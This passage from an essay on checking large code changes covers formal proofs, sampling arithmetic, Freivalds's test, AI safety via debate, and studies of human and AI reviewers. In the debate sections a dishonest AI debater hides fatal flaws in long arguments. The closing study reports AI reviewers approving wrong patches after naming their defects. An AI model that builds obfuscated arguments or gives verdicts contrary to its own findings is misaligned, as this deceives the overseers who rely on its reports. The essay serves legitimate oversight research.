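The frame rule then says:

If {P} C {Q}, then {P \* R} C {Q \* R}.

R, called the frame, can be any statement about memory that the code doesn't use. Suppose someone has proved that a version of `credit` that takes cents raises the customer's balance from c to c + 30. The frame rule then guarantees that if a separate merchant's account holds m before the call, it still holds m afterwards. The same is true of the other million accounts, and nobody has to read more code to know it. Infer's *Separation logic and bi-abduction* traces the name to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, and from there to animation, where the background stays the same while the characters move.

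This works because {P} C {Q} in separation logic adds a requirement to Hoare's original method: C can use no existing memory outside the part that P describes. If `credit` also updated a shared `daily_total`, the proof would fail until somebody added `daily_total` to the precondition. Most everyday languages have no such requirement. A Python function's first line lists its inputs but not everything it might change, so a reviewer has to read the function, and any functions it calls, to find out what it doesn't change.

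Tools can do some of this reading. O'Hearn describes Infer, a program that Facebook used to check code changes before merging them. Facebook's programmers were submitting thousands of changes a day to a codebase of millions of lines, which was too much to analyse from scratch each time, so Infer works out roughly which memory the changed code uses and checks that code by itself. It was catching thousands of bugs a month. But tools like this detect particular kinds of error, such as using memory that the program has already released, and would not detect that a customer had received dollars instead of cents.

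### When two refunds run at the same time

The frame rule helps when parts of a program use separate memory, but sometimes they have to share it. In the earlier example of two employees who each refund 60 on the same payment of 100, both requests use the same remaining balance:

```
if amount <= payment.remaining:
    # amount <= payment.remaining
    payment.remaining = payment.remaining - amount
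```

The comment states what a proof would assert at that point. It's true when either request runs alone. But if both requests pass the check before either one subtracts, the first subtraction lowers the balance to 40. This makes the comment false for the other request, which still subtracts.

Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, gave a way to find such errors without imagining every possible order of events. One first proves each process correct as if it ran alone. Then, for every statement A in one process's proof and every assignment T in another process, one checks that T can't make A false:

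{A and the precondition of T} T {A}

If every check succeeds, the proofs are free of interference and remain valid when the processes run together. For the refunds, A and the precondition of T are both "60 is at most `remaining`", and T subtracts 60. If `remaining` starts at 100, A is true before T and false after it, so the check fails. Owicki and Gries noted that testing will rarely find all such mistakes, because the timing that reveals them may never occur during the tests.

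A failed check doesn't always mean that the program is wrong. In one of their examples, x starts at 0, one process adds 1, and another adds 2, each in a single step that nothing can interrupt. A proof that begins with "x is 0" before adding 1 fails the check, because the other process may already have made x equal to 2. Weaker statements solve this:

| Process | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | x is 0 or 2 | x is 1 or 3 |
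| Adds 2 | x is 0 or 1 | x is 2 or 3 |

No step of either process can make the other's statements false. Once both have finished, both "after" statements are true, so x must be 3. This requires each process to update x in a single step. If reading x and writing it back are separate actions, both processes might read 0, and x could end up as 1 or 2.

This method is less local than it looks, because it checks every process against every other. If each process has five statements and five assignments, two processes need 50 checks and ten need 2,250. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in his commentary on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, describes the method as just a particular way to organise the proof of a single global invariant.

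Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, objected that the checks for interference need the finished proofs of all the processes, so programmers might discover only at the end that they had built everything on a wrong assumption. He proposed adding two conditions to each part's specification. A rely-condition states what the part assumes about the changes others make, and a guarantee-condition limits the changes it makes itself. The parts are compatible if each one's guarantee-condition satisfies the rely-conditions of all the others.

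For `refund`, the rely-condition would be that no other code lowers `payment.remaining` between the check and the subtraction. But `refund` itself lowers `payment.remaining` and does nothing to avoid doing so between another copy's check and subtraction. Comparing the two conditions is therefore enough to show that two copies can't safely run at the same time.

The usual remedy is a lock, which only one process can hold at a time. If `refund` takes the payment's lock before the check and releases it after the subtraction, the balance can't change in between, provided that all other code that changes the balance also takes the lock, including code outside the change under review. If the existing code for chargebacks lowers `payment.remaining` without taking the lock, the new refund function can still go wrong.

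### What types, contracts and module boundaries contribute

Few teams write full proofs, partly because of the effort required. O'Hearn mentions a 2,832-line proof for 134 lines of message-authentication code. But ordinary programming tools can establish some of the same conditions with much less work.

Types can catch the original cents-and-dollars error. Suppose the programmers define `Cents` and `Dollars` as separate types and write:

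```
def debit(account, amount: Cents): ...
def credit(account, amount: Dollars): ...
```

A type checker will then reject `credit(customer, amount)` if `amount` is in cents, anywhere in the code it checks, including functions that no reviewer opens. But it will accept `credit(customer, Dollars(amount // 100))`, because the units are right even if rounding down loses 50 cents. In Python, somebody has to run the type checker, because Python itself doesn't enforce these labels.

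Some type systems also limit sharing. Rust's compiler normally rejects a call that passes the same account as two inputs the function can change. This would prevent the error in the merchant's refund to itself. Rust's rules apply only to the program's own memory, so they wouldn't stop two servers from changing the same payment in a database.

Contracts can state relations that types usually leave out. In `refund`, the agent could save the two balances' total before the debit and compare it afterwards:

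```
before = merchant.balance + customer.balance
debit(merchant, amount)
credit(customer, amount)
assert merchant.balance + customer.balance == before
```

With the original error, any successful call to `refund` would fail this check, even in a test of something else. With the `// 100` version, the check would fail only when the refund wasn't a whole number of dollars. A check like this covers only the refunds that happen, and it relies on no other code changing either balance in the meantime.

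Languages such as Dafny can prove contracts for all inputs before the program runs. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that even a simple function may need more lines of contracts and invariants than of code. AI can now do much of this work. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 92.7% success rate on one benchmark of Dafny proofs. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that code can pass verification against a specification too weak to express what people wanted. If the contracts for `debit` and `credit` required only that balances never become negative, Dafny could prove both and the customer would still get $3,000.

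Most contracts in everyday code are just comments or descriptions, often written by the agent. In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), AI models looked for memory errors by summarising each function in plain language and then using the summary to judge the functions that call it. According to the paper, a condition missing from a summary can lead to larger errors when the model combines the parts. On one collection of programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised fewer false alarms with the summaries, 96 instead of 153, and still caught all 897 errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also raised fewer false alarms, but missed 25 errors instead of 4. A comment such as "adds the amount to the account" could mislead a human reviewer in the same way, because it doesn't give the unit.

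Contracts also help with later changes. Hoare wrote that it is always valid to replace one piece of code with another that meets the same criterion of correctness, which would mean that a reviewer of the new version needn't reread the code that uses it. This assumes that the other code relies only on the contract. Teodorescu and Parent give an example in which it doesn't:

```
def add_one(x): return x + 2
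def add_three(x): return 1 + add_one(x)
```

Here `add_three` works only because `add_one` is wrong. An agent that corrected `add_one` to match its name would break `add_three`, and a reviewer who looked only at the correction would approve it.

Module boundaries reduce how much code a reviewer has to check. A module is a group of functions and data, and many languages let programmers hide some of the data from code outside it. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) explain that without such hiding, the specifications of functions elsewhere might have to describe the module's internal data, and changing that data would mean changing all those specifications. If only the accounts module can write to `balance`, a reviewer can confirm that balances never become negative by reading that module instead of searching the whole program. Python programmers usually mark internal data by starting its name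 with an underscore, but the language doesn't stop outside code from changing it.

A well-chosen boundary can even turn a relation between two functions into a local invariant. The accounts module could hide `debit` and `credit` and offer a single function for moving money:

```
def transfer(source, target, amount):    # amount in cents
    if source is target or not 0 < amount <= source.balance:
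        raise ValueError
    source.balance = source.balance - amount
    target.balance = target.balance + amount
```

A reader can see from these lines alone that `transfer` subtracts and adds the same amount, so the total stays the same if nothing else changes the balances while it runs. To prevent such changes, `transfer` would have to lock both accounts, and any other function in the module that changes a balance would have to lock that account too.

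## Checking only a sample of the parts

Proving a change correct by checking its parts separately requires checking every part and how the parts connect. The reviewer of the refund change read 8 of its 40 functions, so they don't have such a proof, and one wrong function among the other 32 could break refunds even if the 8 are correct. The reviewer may still be able to estimate how likely it is that an error remains. Whether they can depends mostly on how they chose the 8 and whether reading a single function would reveal the error.

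### What reading 8 of 40 functions can find

Suppose the reviewer drew the 8 at random, and 2 of the 40 functions are faulty. The first faulty function is among the 32 unread ones with probability 32/40. If it is, the second is among the remaining 31 unread functions with probability 31/39. The chance of reading neither is

32/40 × 31/39 = 0.636, or 64%

With more faulty functions the product gets longer (the next factor is 30/38), so the chance of missing them all falls.

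A reviewer can also read a faulty function without noticing the fault. Say they recognise it half the time, which is only a round number, since real rates vary with the reviewer and the error. The chance of reading exactly one of the two faulty functions is 32.8%, and of reading both, 3.6%. The chance of finding nothing is then

0.636 + 0.328 × 1/2 + 0.036 × 1/4 = 0.809, or 81%

So a change with two faulty functions would look clean about four times out of five. If half of the agent's changes had two faulty functions and the other half had none, finding no faults in the sample would lower the probability that this change is faulty only from 50% to 45%.

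Sampling is much better at catching a mistake that the agent repeated than one it made only once. If the agent misunderstood the request and made the same error in 10 of the 40 functions, a random sample of 8 would include at least one of those 10 functions 92% of the time.

### Errors that take two functions to see

In the cents-and-dollars example, changing either `debit` or `credit` to match the other would fix the refund, so it makes little sense to ask which one is wrong. Relational errors are typically like this. The Django patch that wrote session data in a format the existing decoder couldn't read was probably another example.

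Suppose the agent wrote both functions, and only someone who reads both can see the mismatch. The chance that a random sample of 8 includes the pair is

8/40 × 7/39 = 0.036, or 3.6%

Forty functions form 780 pairs, and a reviewer who reads 8 functions chosen at random covers only 28 of them, so the chance of reading both functions in a given pair is about 3.6%. Reading 20 functions raises that chance to 20/40 × 19/39, or 24%. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read 39 of the 40.

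| Error | 8 functions read | 20 read | All 40 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty function | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Two faulty functions, either of which reveals a fault | 36% | 76% | 100% |
| Two functions that don't fit together | 3.6% | 24% | 100% |
| An error visible in no single function or pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are the chances of reading enough to see the error, so they are upper limits on the chance of noticing it. The third row is also too high for a reviewer who samples only edited functions. In the original example, the agent used the existing function `credit` without editing it, so this reviewer would never open it and would miss the mismatch even after reading all 40.

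The last row covers errors like the clash between the three nightly jobs, which a reviewer could miss even after asking about every pair. It also covers some omissions. For example, if the bank can reject a refund after the ledger has recorded it, and nobody wrote the code to reverse the entry, every existing function may still be correct. Checking more parts or pairs doesn't help with these errors, so somebody has to ask a question about the whole system.

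### Choosing at random or by risk

If the reviewer picks the 8 functions at random and finds no faults, the result supports a conclusion about all 40, regardless of where this agent tends to make mistakes. However, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that no more than 11 of the 40 are faulty. If 11 were faulty, a random sample of 8 would miss all of them 5.6% of the time, and if 12 were faulty, it would miss them 4.0% of the time. If the reviewer recognises a faulty function only half the time, the limit rises from 11 to 24.

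Most reviewers would sensibly start with the functions that look risky. Suppose one of 40 functions is faulty, and the reviewer correctly believes there is an 80% chance that it is among the 10 that handle money. Reading 8 of those 10 gives a 64% chance of reading the faulty one, compared with 20% for a random 8. But if the faulty function is in the code that emails customers, the chance is zero. A clean result shows that the reviewer saw nothing wrong in the 8 functions they read. Anything they conclude about the other 32 depends on their judgement of where the risk was.

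For a single change of this size, choosing which parts to check by risk seems clearly better, because the upper limit a random sample gives on the share of faulty parts is too loose to be much use. Random sampling is more useful for judging the agent. If a company checked 300 functions drawn at random from a month of the agent's changes and found no faults, it could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the functions were faulty, or about 2% if its reviewers recognise only half of the faulty ones.

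Risk can also guide which functions a reviewer reads together. Suppose the 40 functions contain 60 calls to one another. A random sample of 8 would include both the caller and the called function for only about two of those calls on average. A reviewer who starts at `refund` and follows the calls until they have read eight functions will have read both for at least seven calls.

All of these estimates fail if somebody places the errors to avoid the sample.

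### Freivalds's test

Some spot-checks give far stronger guarantees because a single error affects almost everything the checker might look at. The standard example is checking the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. If matrices A and B each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a program multiplying them in the ordinary way does a billion multiplications. Suppose it returns a table C in which one of the million entries is wrong. Recomputing 20 entries at random would give a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the error.

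In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much better test of whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The checker makes a random list r of 0s and 1s, one for each column of B. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the product, the two results always agree.

Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent*, gives a small example in which C is wrong. A and B both have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their product should be that same matrix. The proposed C has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1) instead. There are four possible lists:

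| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | Error caught |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Error caught |

A wrong product of any size passes one round at most half the time. Suppose an entry in C is off by d, and every item of r is fixed except the one for that entry's column. Changing that item from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, in the wrong entry's row, by d. The difference can't be zero in both cases, so at least one of the two choices reveals the error.

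Each round is a fresh draw, so a wrong product has at most a (1/2)^20 chance of passing twenty rounds, which is less than one in a million. Twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. This bound on the error holds only if the draws are random. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a checker that sometimes uses lists chosen during its conversation with an AI model. If only half of the lists are random, a wrong product could have up to a 3/4 chance of passing each round, and twenty rounds could then miss it about once in 315 attempts.

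Accepting this small risk of error makes the test fast. Chen proved that the number of steps needed to check a product of real matrices with no chance of error grows with the same power of the matrix size as the number needed to multiply them. Chen takes the value of that power, 9/4, from an OpenAI preprint. The number of steps in one round of Freivalds's test grows only with the square of the matrix size.

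Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, generalised such tests to other problems. Their program checker judges one answer at a time. According to UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, the checker must always approve the answer if the program is right on every input, and must reject the answer with very high probability if it is wrong. The lecture's example is Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which is faster than the standard method but more complex, so bugs are more likely. Freivalds's test can check its results without anyone reading the code.

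A checker's approval applies only to the answer it checked, and the program's next answer could be wrong, so in practice the program has to run the checker every time. The checker also needs a relation that only right answers satisfy. For refunds, it is easy to check after each one that the total of all balances stays the same, but this also holds when the money goes to the wrong customer.

### Proofs that are wrong in many places

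Matrix products have a structure that makes a single error easy to detect. In the early 1990s, computer scientists found a way to give any formal mathematical proof a similar structure.

One bad line can invalidate an ordinary proof of several thousand pages, so someone who reads only a sample of the pages has the same problem as the refund reviewer. Arora explains in *How NP Got a New Definition* that a computer can rewrite the proof as a probabilistically checkable proof, which a reader can check by examining a few randomly chosen bits. Under the definition in Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* (2007), a true claim has some proof that always passes the check, and anything submitted as a proof of a false claim passes at most half the time. Repeating the check quickly lowers the chance of accepting a false claim. According to Arora, that chance is about 2^−100 for a reader who examines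 300 bits.

Simply copying each line many times wouldn't work, because a dishonest author could put the bad line in only one place. The rewriting uses error-correcting codes instead. In one simple code, the author replaces a message of three bits with eight bits, one for each way of choosing some of the three. Each new bit records whether the chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s:

| Message | None | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 1st and 2nd | 1st and 3rd | 2nd and 3rd | All |
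|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The messages differ in one bit out of three, but their encodings differ in four out of eight. With this code, the encodings of any two different messages of the same length differ in exactly half their bits.

A dishonest author might submit a table that doesn't encode any message, so the reader has to test for that too. The reader picks two columns at random, adds their entries (counting 1 + 1 as 0), and compares the sum with the entry for the two columns' combination. In the table above, the entries for "1st" and "2nd" must add up to the entry for "1st and 2nd". If a table differs from every proper encoding in at least 20% of its entries, it fails this three-entry test at least 10% of the time. The reader then uses more random checks to test whether the encoded message is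 a valid proof. Arora describes the underlying idea as "the ability to verify global properties by a few random spot-checks".

The redundancy makes proofs longer. The simple code above doubles in length with every extra bit of the message, so practical constructions use more compact codes. *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, by Harsha and Sudan, describes a check that reads 16 bits and rejects false proofs nearly half the time. The proof it reads grows slightly faster than the cube of the original proof's length, though later constructions produce far shorter proofs. The original proof also has to be in a formal language that a computer can process, so a company would first need a formal proof that its refund code is correct.

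When a computation is split into chunks that are proved separately, a proof of one chunk, however strong, is no evidence about a chunk that nobody checked. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes such a system for proving that a language model's output came from the stated computation. An auditor can ask for proofs of the first and last chunks and a random sample of the rest, but only proofs of every chunk give full coverage.

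Ordinary code is much more like the original proof than the rewritten one. Arora and Barak quote two computer scientists, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, who called computation "an inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object", because a tiny change can reverse its result. If the agent writes `amount < remaining` instead of `amount <= remaining`, the service refuses every full refund, yet the other 39 functions can be identical to those of a correct program, so even a careful reading of them would not reveal the error. Programmers also try to write each rule only once, which is good practice but leaves fewer places where a mistake could show.

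### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A reviewer wouldn't need to sample if someone who knew the code could point to the error. This is part of the idea behind AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One breaks its case into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to dispute, and they continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

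*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large AI-written pull request. An AI reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The AI author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the change.

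This works if the AI reviewer can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people in both roles and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. The argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false, but can only say that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

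Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test shows that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks a number X and claims that no factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could also factor the number, which is extremely hard. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and almost every range the judge checks will contain no factor, as the debater claimed.

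Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is hard. They were more worried by their debates on physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string, where the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. To build a dishonest argument, a debater keeps picking claims that would probably be true if their answer were right, but have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has many false but reasonable-sounding claims to use.

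Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so a judge can't reject an argument just for having many steps. In some of the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps. Similarly, if the refund reviewer has read all 40 functions and each is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, there is still a 33% chance that at least one is wrong.

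Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust such arguments only when a random search would find a flaw if there were one. That is possible if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough to be wrong only when it contains many flaws. A change to 40 functions that all have to be right is not robust in this sense, and it is too large for 8 readings to reliably find a single flaw.

### Giving each step a probability

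One response is to require a complete written argument up front. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a code change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the computation that people can judge may be far too long to write out, even if the AI's own version is short.

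Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different debate, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and together. The prover then picks one claim and marks the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong.

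Suppose the prover makes 40 claims, one for each function in the refund change, and exactly one is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 97.5% chance of being true, and adds that exactly one of them is false, so the change as a whole is wrong. The prover might pick a claim and say that 97.5% is too low. If the claim is true, the prover gains 0.025, and if it is false, it loses 0.975. On average it gets

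39/40 × 0.025 − 1/40 × 0.975 = 0

If the prover can't locate an error either, it can't benefit from it. But a dishonest estimator could give the same probabilities for a correct change. Its overall conclusion would then be completely wrong, but an honest prover would gain very little by objecting because each probability would be only 2.5 percentage points too low.

To deal with this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the honest prover has a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For 40 functions that must all be right, ρ is 40. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly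 as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels of smaller claims. With two levels, that is on the order of 16 debates for the drug example and 1,600 for the 40 functions.

The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. Under both assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest prover can win against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can at least match a dishonest prover on average, even if the prover's argument is unstable. The method therefore errs towards rejection, and may turn down a correct change if the only available justification for it is fragile. For code, they suggest that the prover supply enough tests to show that the change is probably correct, even if the estimator doubts any one of them.

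The estimator may need considerably more computing power than the prover. The proven upper limit on this extra computing power grows roughly eightfold with each claim added at a level, so forty claims would have to be split across several levels of a few claims each. The results are purely theoretical so far, and the 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that an AI rewarded this way over many debates in training does best by answering correctly. A judge can't use it to determine whether the refund change in front of them is right.

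## Reading a change: what human and AI reviewers miss

The sampling calculations assumed that a reviewer who reads a faulty function notices the fault half the time. Researchers have measured actual detection rates, mostly by planting errors in code and counting the reviewers who report them. The rates range from 3% to about 99%, depending on the error, the reviewer and the instructions.

### What reviews mostly find

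Most of the problems that reviewers report concern how easy the code will be to understand and change later, rather than what it does. A 2009 study by Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius, cited in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), found that 77% of the issues reviewers identified were of this kind, and 23% concerned what the program did. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result, in which about 15% of the edits that developers made because of a review changed how the program worked.

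Developers also use review to understand a change, as Farrag (2026) notes in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, citing a 2013 study by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird. The percentages cover only the problems people found. To measure how many errors people missed, somebody has to know the errors beforehand.

### Missing a missing check

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them experienced programmers, to review about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' vacations. Each person's code contained one of two security flaws. One version pasted text from the user straight into a database query, which lets an attacker add their own commands (SQL injection). The other didn't check the range of a number the user entered, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. The refund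 change would have the second flaw if the agent had left out `if amount <= 0: raise ValueError`.

Of the 80 people who reviewed code with the SQL injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 who reviewed code with the missing check, 14 (21%) did. Both flaws occur because the code trusts its input, and their fixes are similar. But many programmers recognise SQL injection on sight because it is a textbook example, whereas with a missing check there is no code to recognise. Reviewers can easily confirm that a function rejects negative amounts once they think to check.

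Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who hadn't found it to look again. Another 13 people found the database flaw and 7 found the missing check, but 60 of the 146 still missed the flaw after the warning. Eight of those whose code had the missing check said they had mistaken a different bug for the vulnerability. That bug was an ordinary functional one, which the researchers had also planted. About half of all participants reported it in their first review, but nobody found it in the second, when they were looking for security problems.

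### Telling reviewers what to look for

The warning came after people had finished a review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested giving the instruction before the review. They gave 150 people a 160-line change that let users register for a website, and told them to assume it passed all its tests. The change contained two security flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

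| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, using a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, using a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The one-sentence instruction had a very large effect, raising the detection rate for the two flaws combined from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times as high. According to the paper's summary, the instruction made detection eight times as probable, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of times people found a flaw divided by the number of times they missed one.

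Neither checklist added a significant improvement, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws. One reason may be that a checklist can't supply knowledge the reviewer lacks. Among people who had the instruction but no checklist, the usual explanation for missing MD5 was that they didn't know enough about it.

The participants in both experiments were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, so people reviewing their own company's code might do better. The differences between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves. A reviewer can apply this finding by reading the refund change several times with a different question each time, such as "what if the amount is negative?" or "what if two of these run at once?" The instruction helped participants find the kind of problem it named, but neither experiment tested whether it made them worse at finding other kinds.

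### The order of the files

Review tools usually list the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues examined 219,476 changes to 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list got fewer comments. This held after they controlled for the number of edited lines and whether the file contained tests.

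Later files might get fewer comments only because they have fewer problems, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 106 people a change with five short files, planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for about half the people. In one of the files, the description above a function gave a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code tested `membershipLevel > 2`, which leaves out level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last.

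The other bug was a missing `break` statement, which made the program apply two shipping charges to British orders. Participants found it 52% of the time when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. They had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of the participants thought the position of the bugs had not affected them.

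The discount bug is the same kind of mistake as writing `amount < remaining` instead of `amount <= remaining`. Four in ten people missed it even when it was in the best position and the correct rule was written just above the code. A reviewer with limited time can at least open the riskiest files first instead of going in alphabetical order.

Fregnan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tobias Baum and colleagues on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. Reviewers with more working memory were better at finding errors spread over several places in the code, but it made little difference for other errors. The cents-and-dollars error is spread over two functions, so a reviewer reading `credit` has to remember that `debit` takes cents. Opening the two functions side by side would reduce what the reviewer has to remember.

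### Starting from an AI review

Many teams now run an AI reviewer on a change before a person looks at it. The AI's comments may help the person find errors they would have missed. But the person may also keep their attention on the places the comments mention, which is an example of anchoring (being overly influenced by the information seen first), or accept the AI's judgement too readily (automation bias).

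Tufano and colleagues tested this with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. Some of the problems were logic errors, but most concerned the code's structure or documentation. The developers worked alone on a third of the reviews. They started another third from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and the rest from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written these complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatic.

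GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews added very little to them and reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. Their 24 reviews also covered fewer places in the code, with comments on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the 24 unaided reviews. In one program, the code for converting numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16, and GPT-4's review didn't mention it. The AI reviews led developers to report more minor issues but didn't save any time.

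Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's comments. This could be automation bias, but many of the comments were valid. The researchers planted no false comments, so the experiment can't show how readily developers would have kept a wrong one.

Evidence for anchoring in code review is also mixed. In an experiment by Davide Spadini and colleagues, which Fregnan and colleagues describe, seeing an existing comment about one bug didn't make reviewers overlook other kinds of bug, and it reminded them of a kind they didn't usually look for. Perhaps a single comment leaves reviewers feeling that they still have work to do, whereas a full review makes the work look finished.

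The GPT-4 result is outdated as a measure of what AI reviewers can find. A current model would probably list more of the planted problems, which would raise the developers' totals too. But if people still look mainly where the AI review points, they will be no better at finding the errors it leaves out. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has written their own comments, which is easy to try.

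### Do people read AI-written code more carefully?

Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages had a label saying that an AI tool called CodeForgeAI had written them, along with the prompt it had supposedly received. The tool didn't exist, and people had written all the code. Each passage had the label for only some participants, so any difference in how the two groups read it came from the label.

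Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially if it was complex. On one 25-line passage, they spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length whether or not the code was labelled. Shorter jumps usually mean that someone is reading line by line, and longer ones that they are scanning. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants did not read labelled code more thoroughly, although some said they had.

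The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether anyone found them, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped. It might have, because in earlier work the paper cites, people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. Jump length is also a rough measure of care, because someone could read a passage twice at the same pace.

Seven participants used the label in a way that seems worth copying. They treated the prompt as a statement of what the code should do and looked back and forth between the two. Others planned to rely on tests. One engineer would glance at AI-written code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise "depend on the test cases". In an earlier eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues cite, reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch shifted their gaze from the code to the tests, which is a poor strategy if the same machine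 wrote the tests.

### AI reviewers and 90 Django patches

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on errors in code that had already passed its tests. They used the 90 Django patches described earlier, of which they counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort levels, which control how much work a model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews.

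Each reviewer received the original issue and a copy of Django with the patch applied. It could open any file, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the tests used for grading. It was told to reject a patch only if the patch failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost |
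|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

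Even at the best setting, the model accepted 45% of the wrong patches. More effort helped all three models, though Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium. At low effort, Opus ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews, and whenever a model skipped its thinking step, it approved the patch.

The models often noticed a problem and approved the patch anyway. They accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 163 of those reviews they named a specific concern about how the code behaved. In 111, they described the defect that made the patch wrong. A team that looks only at the verdict would miss these comments.

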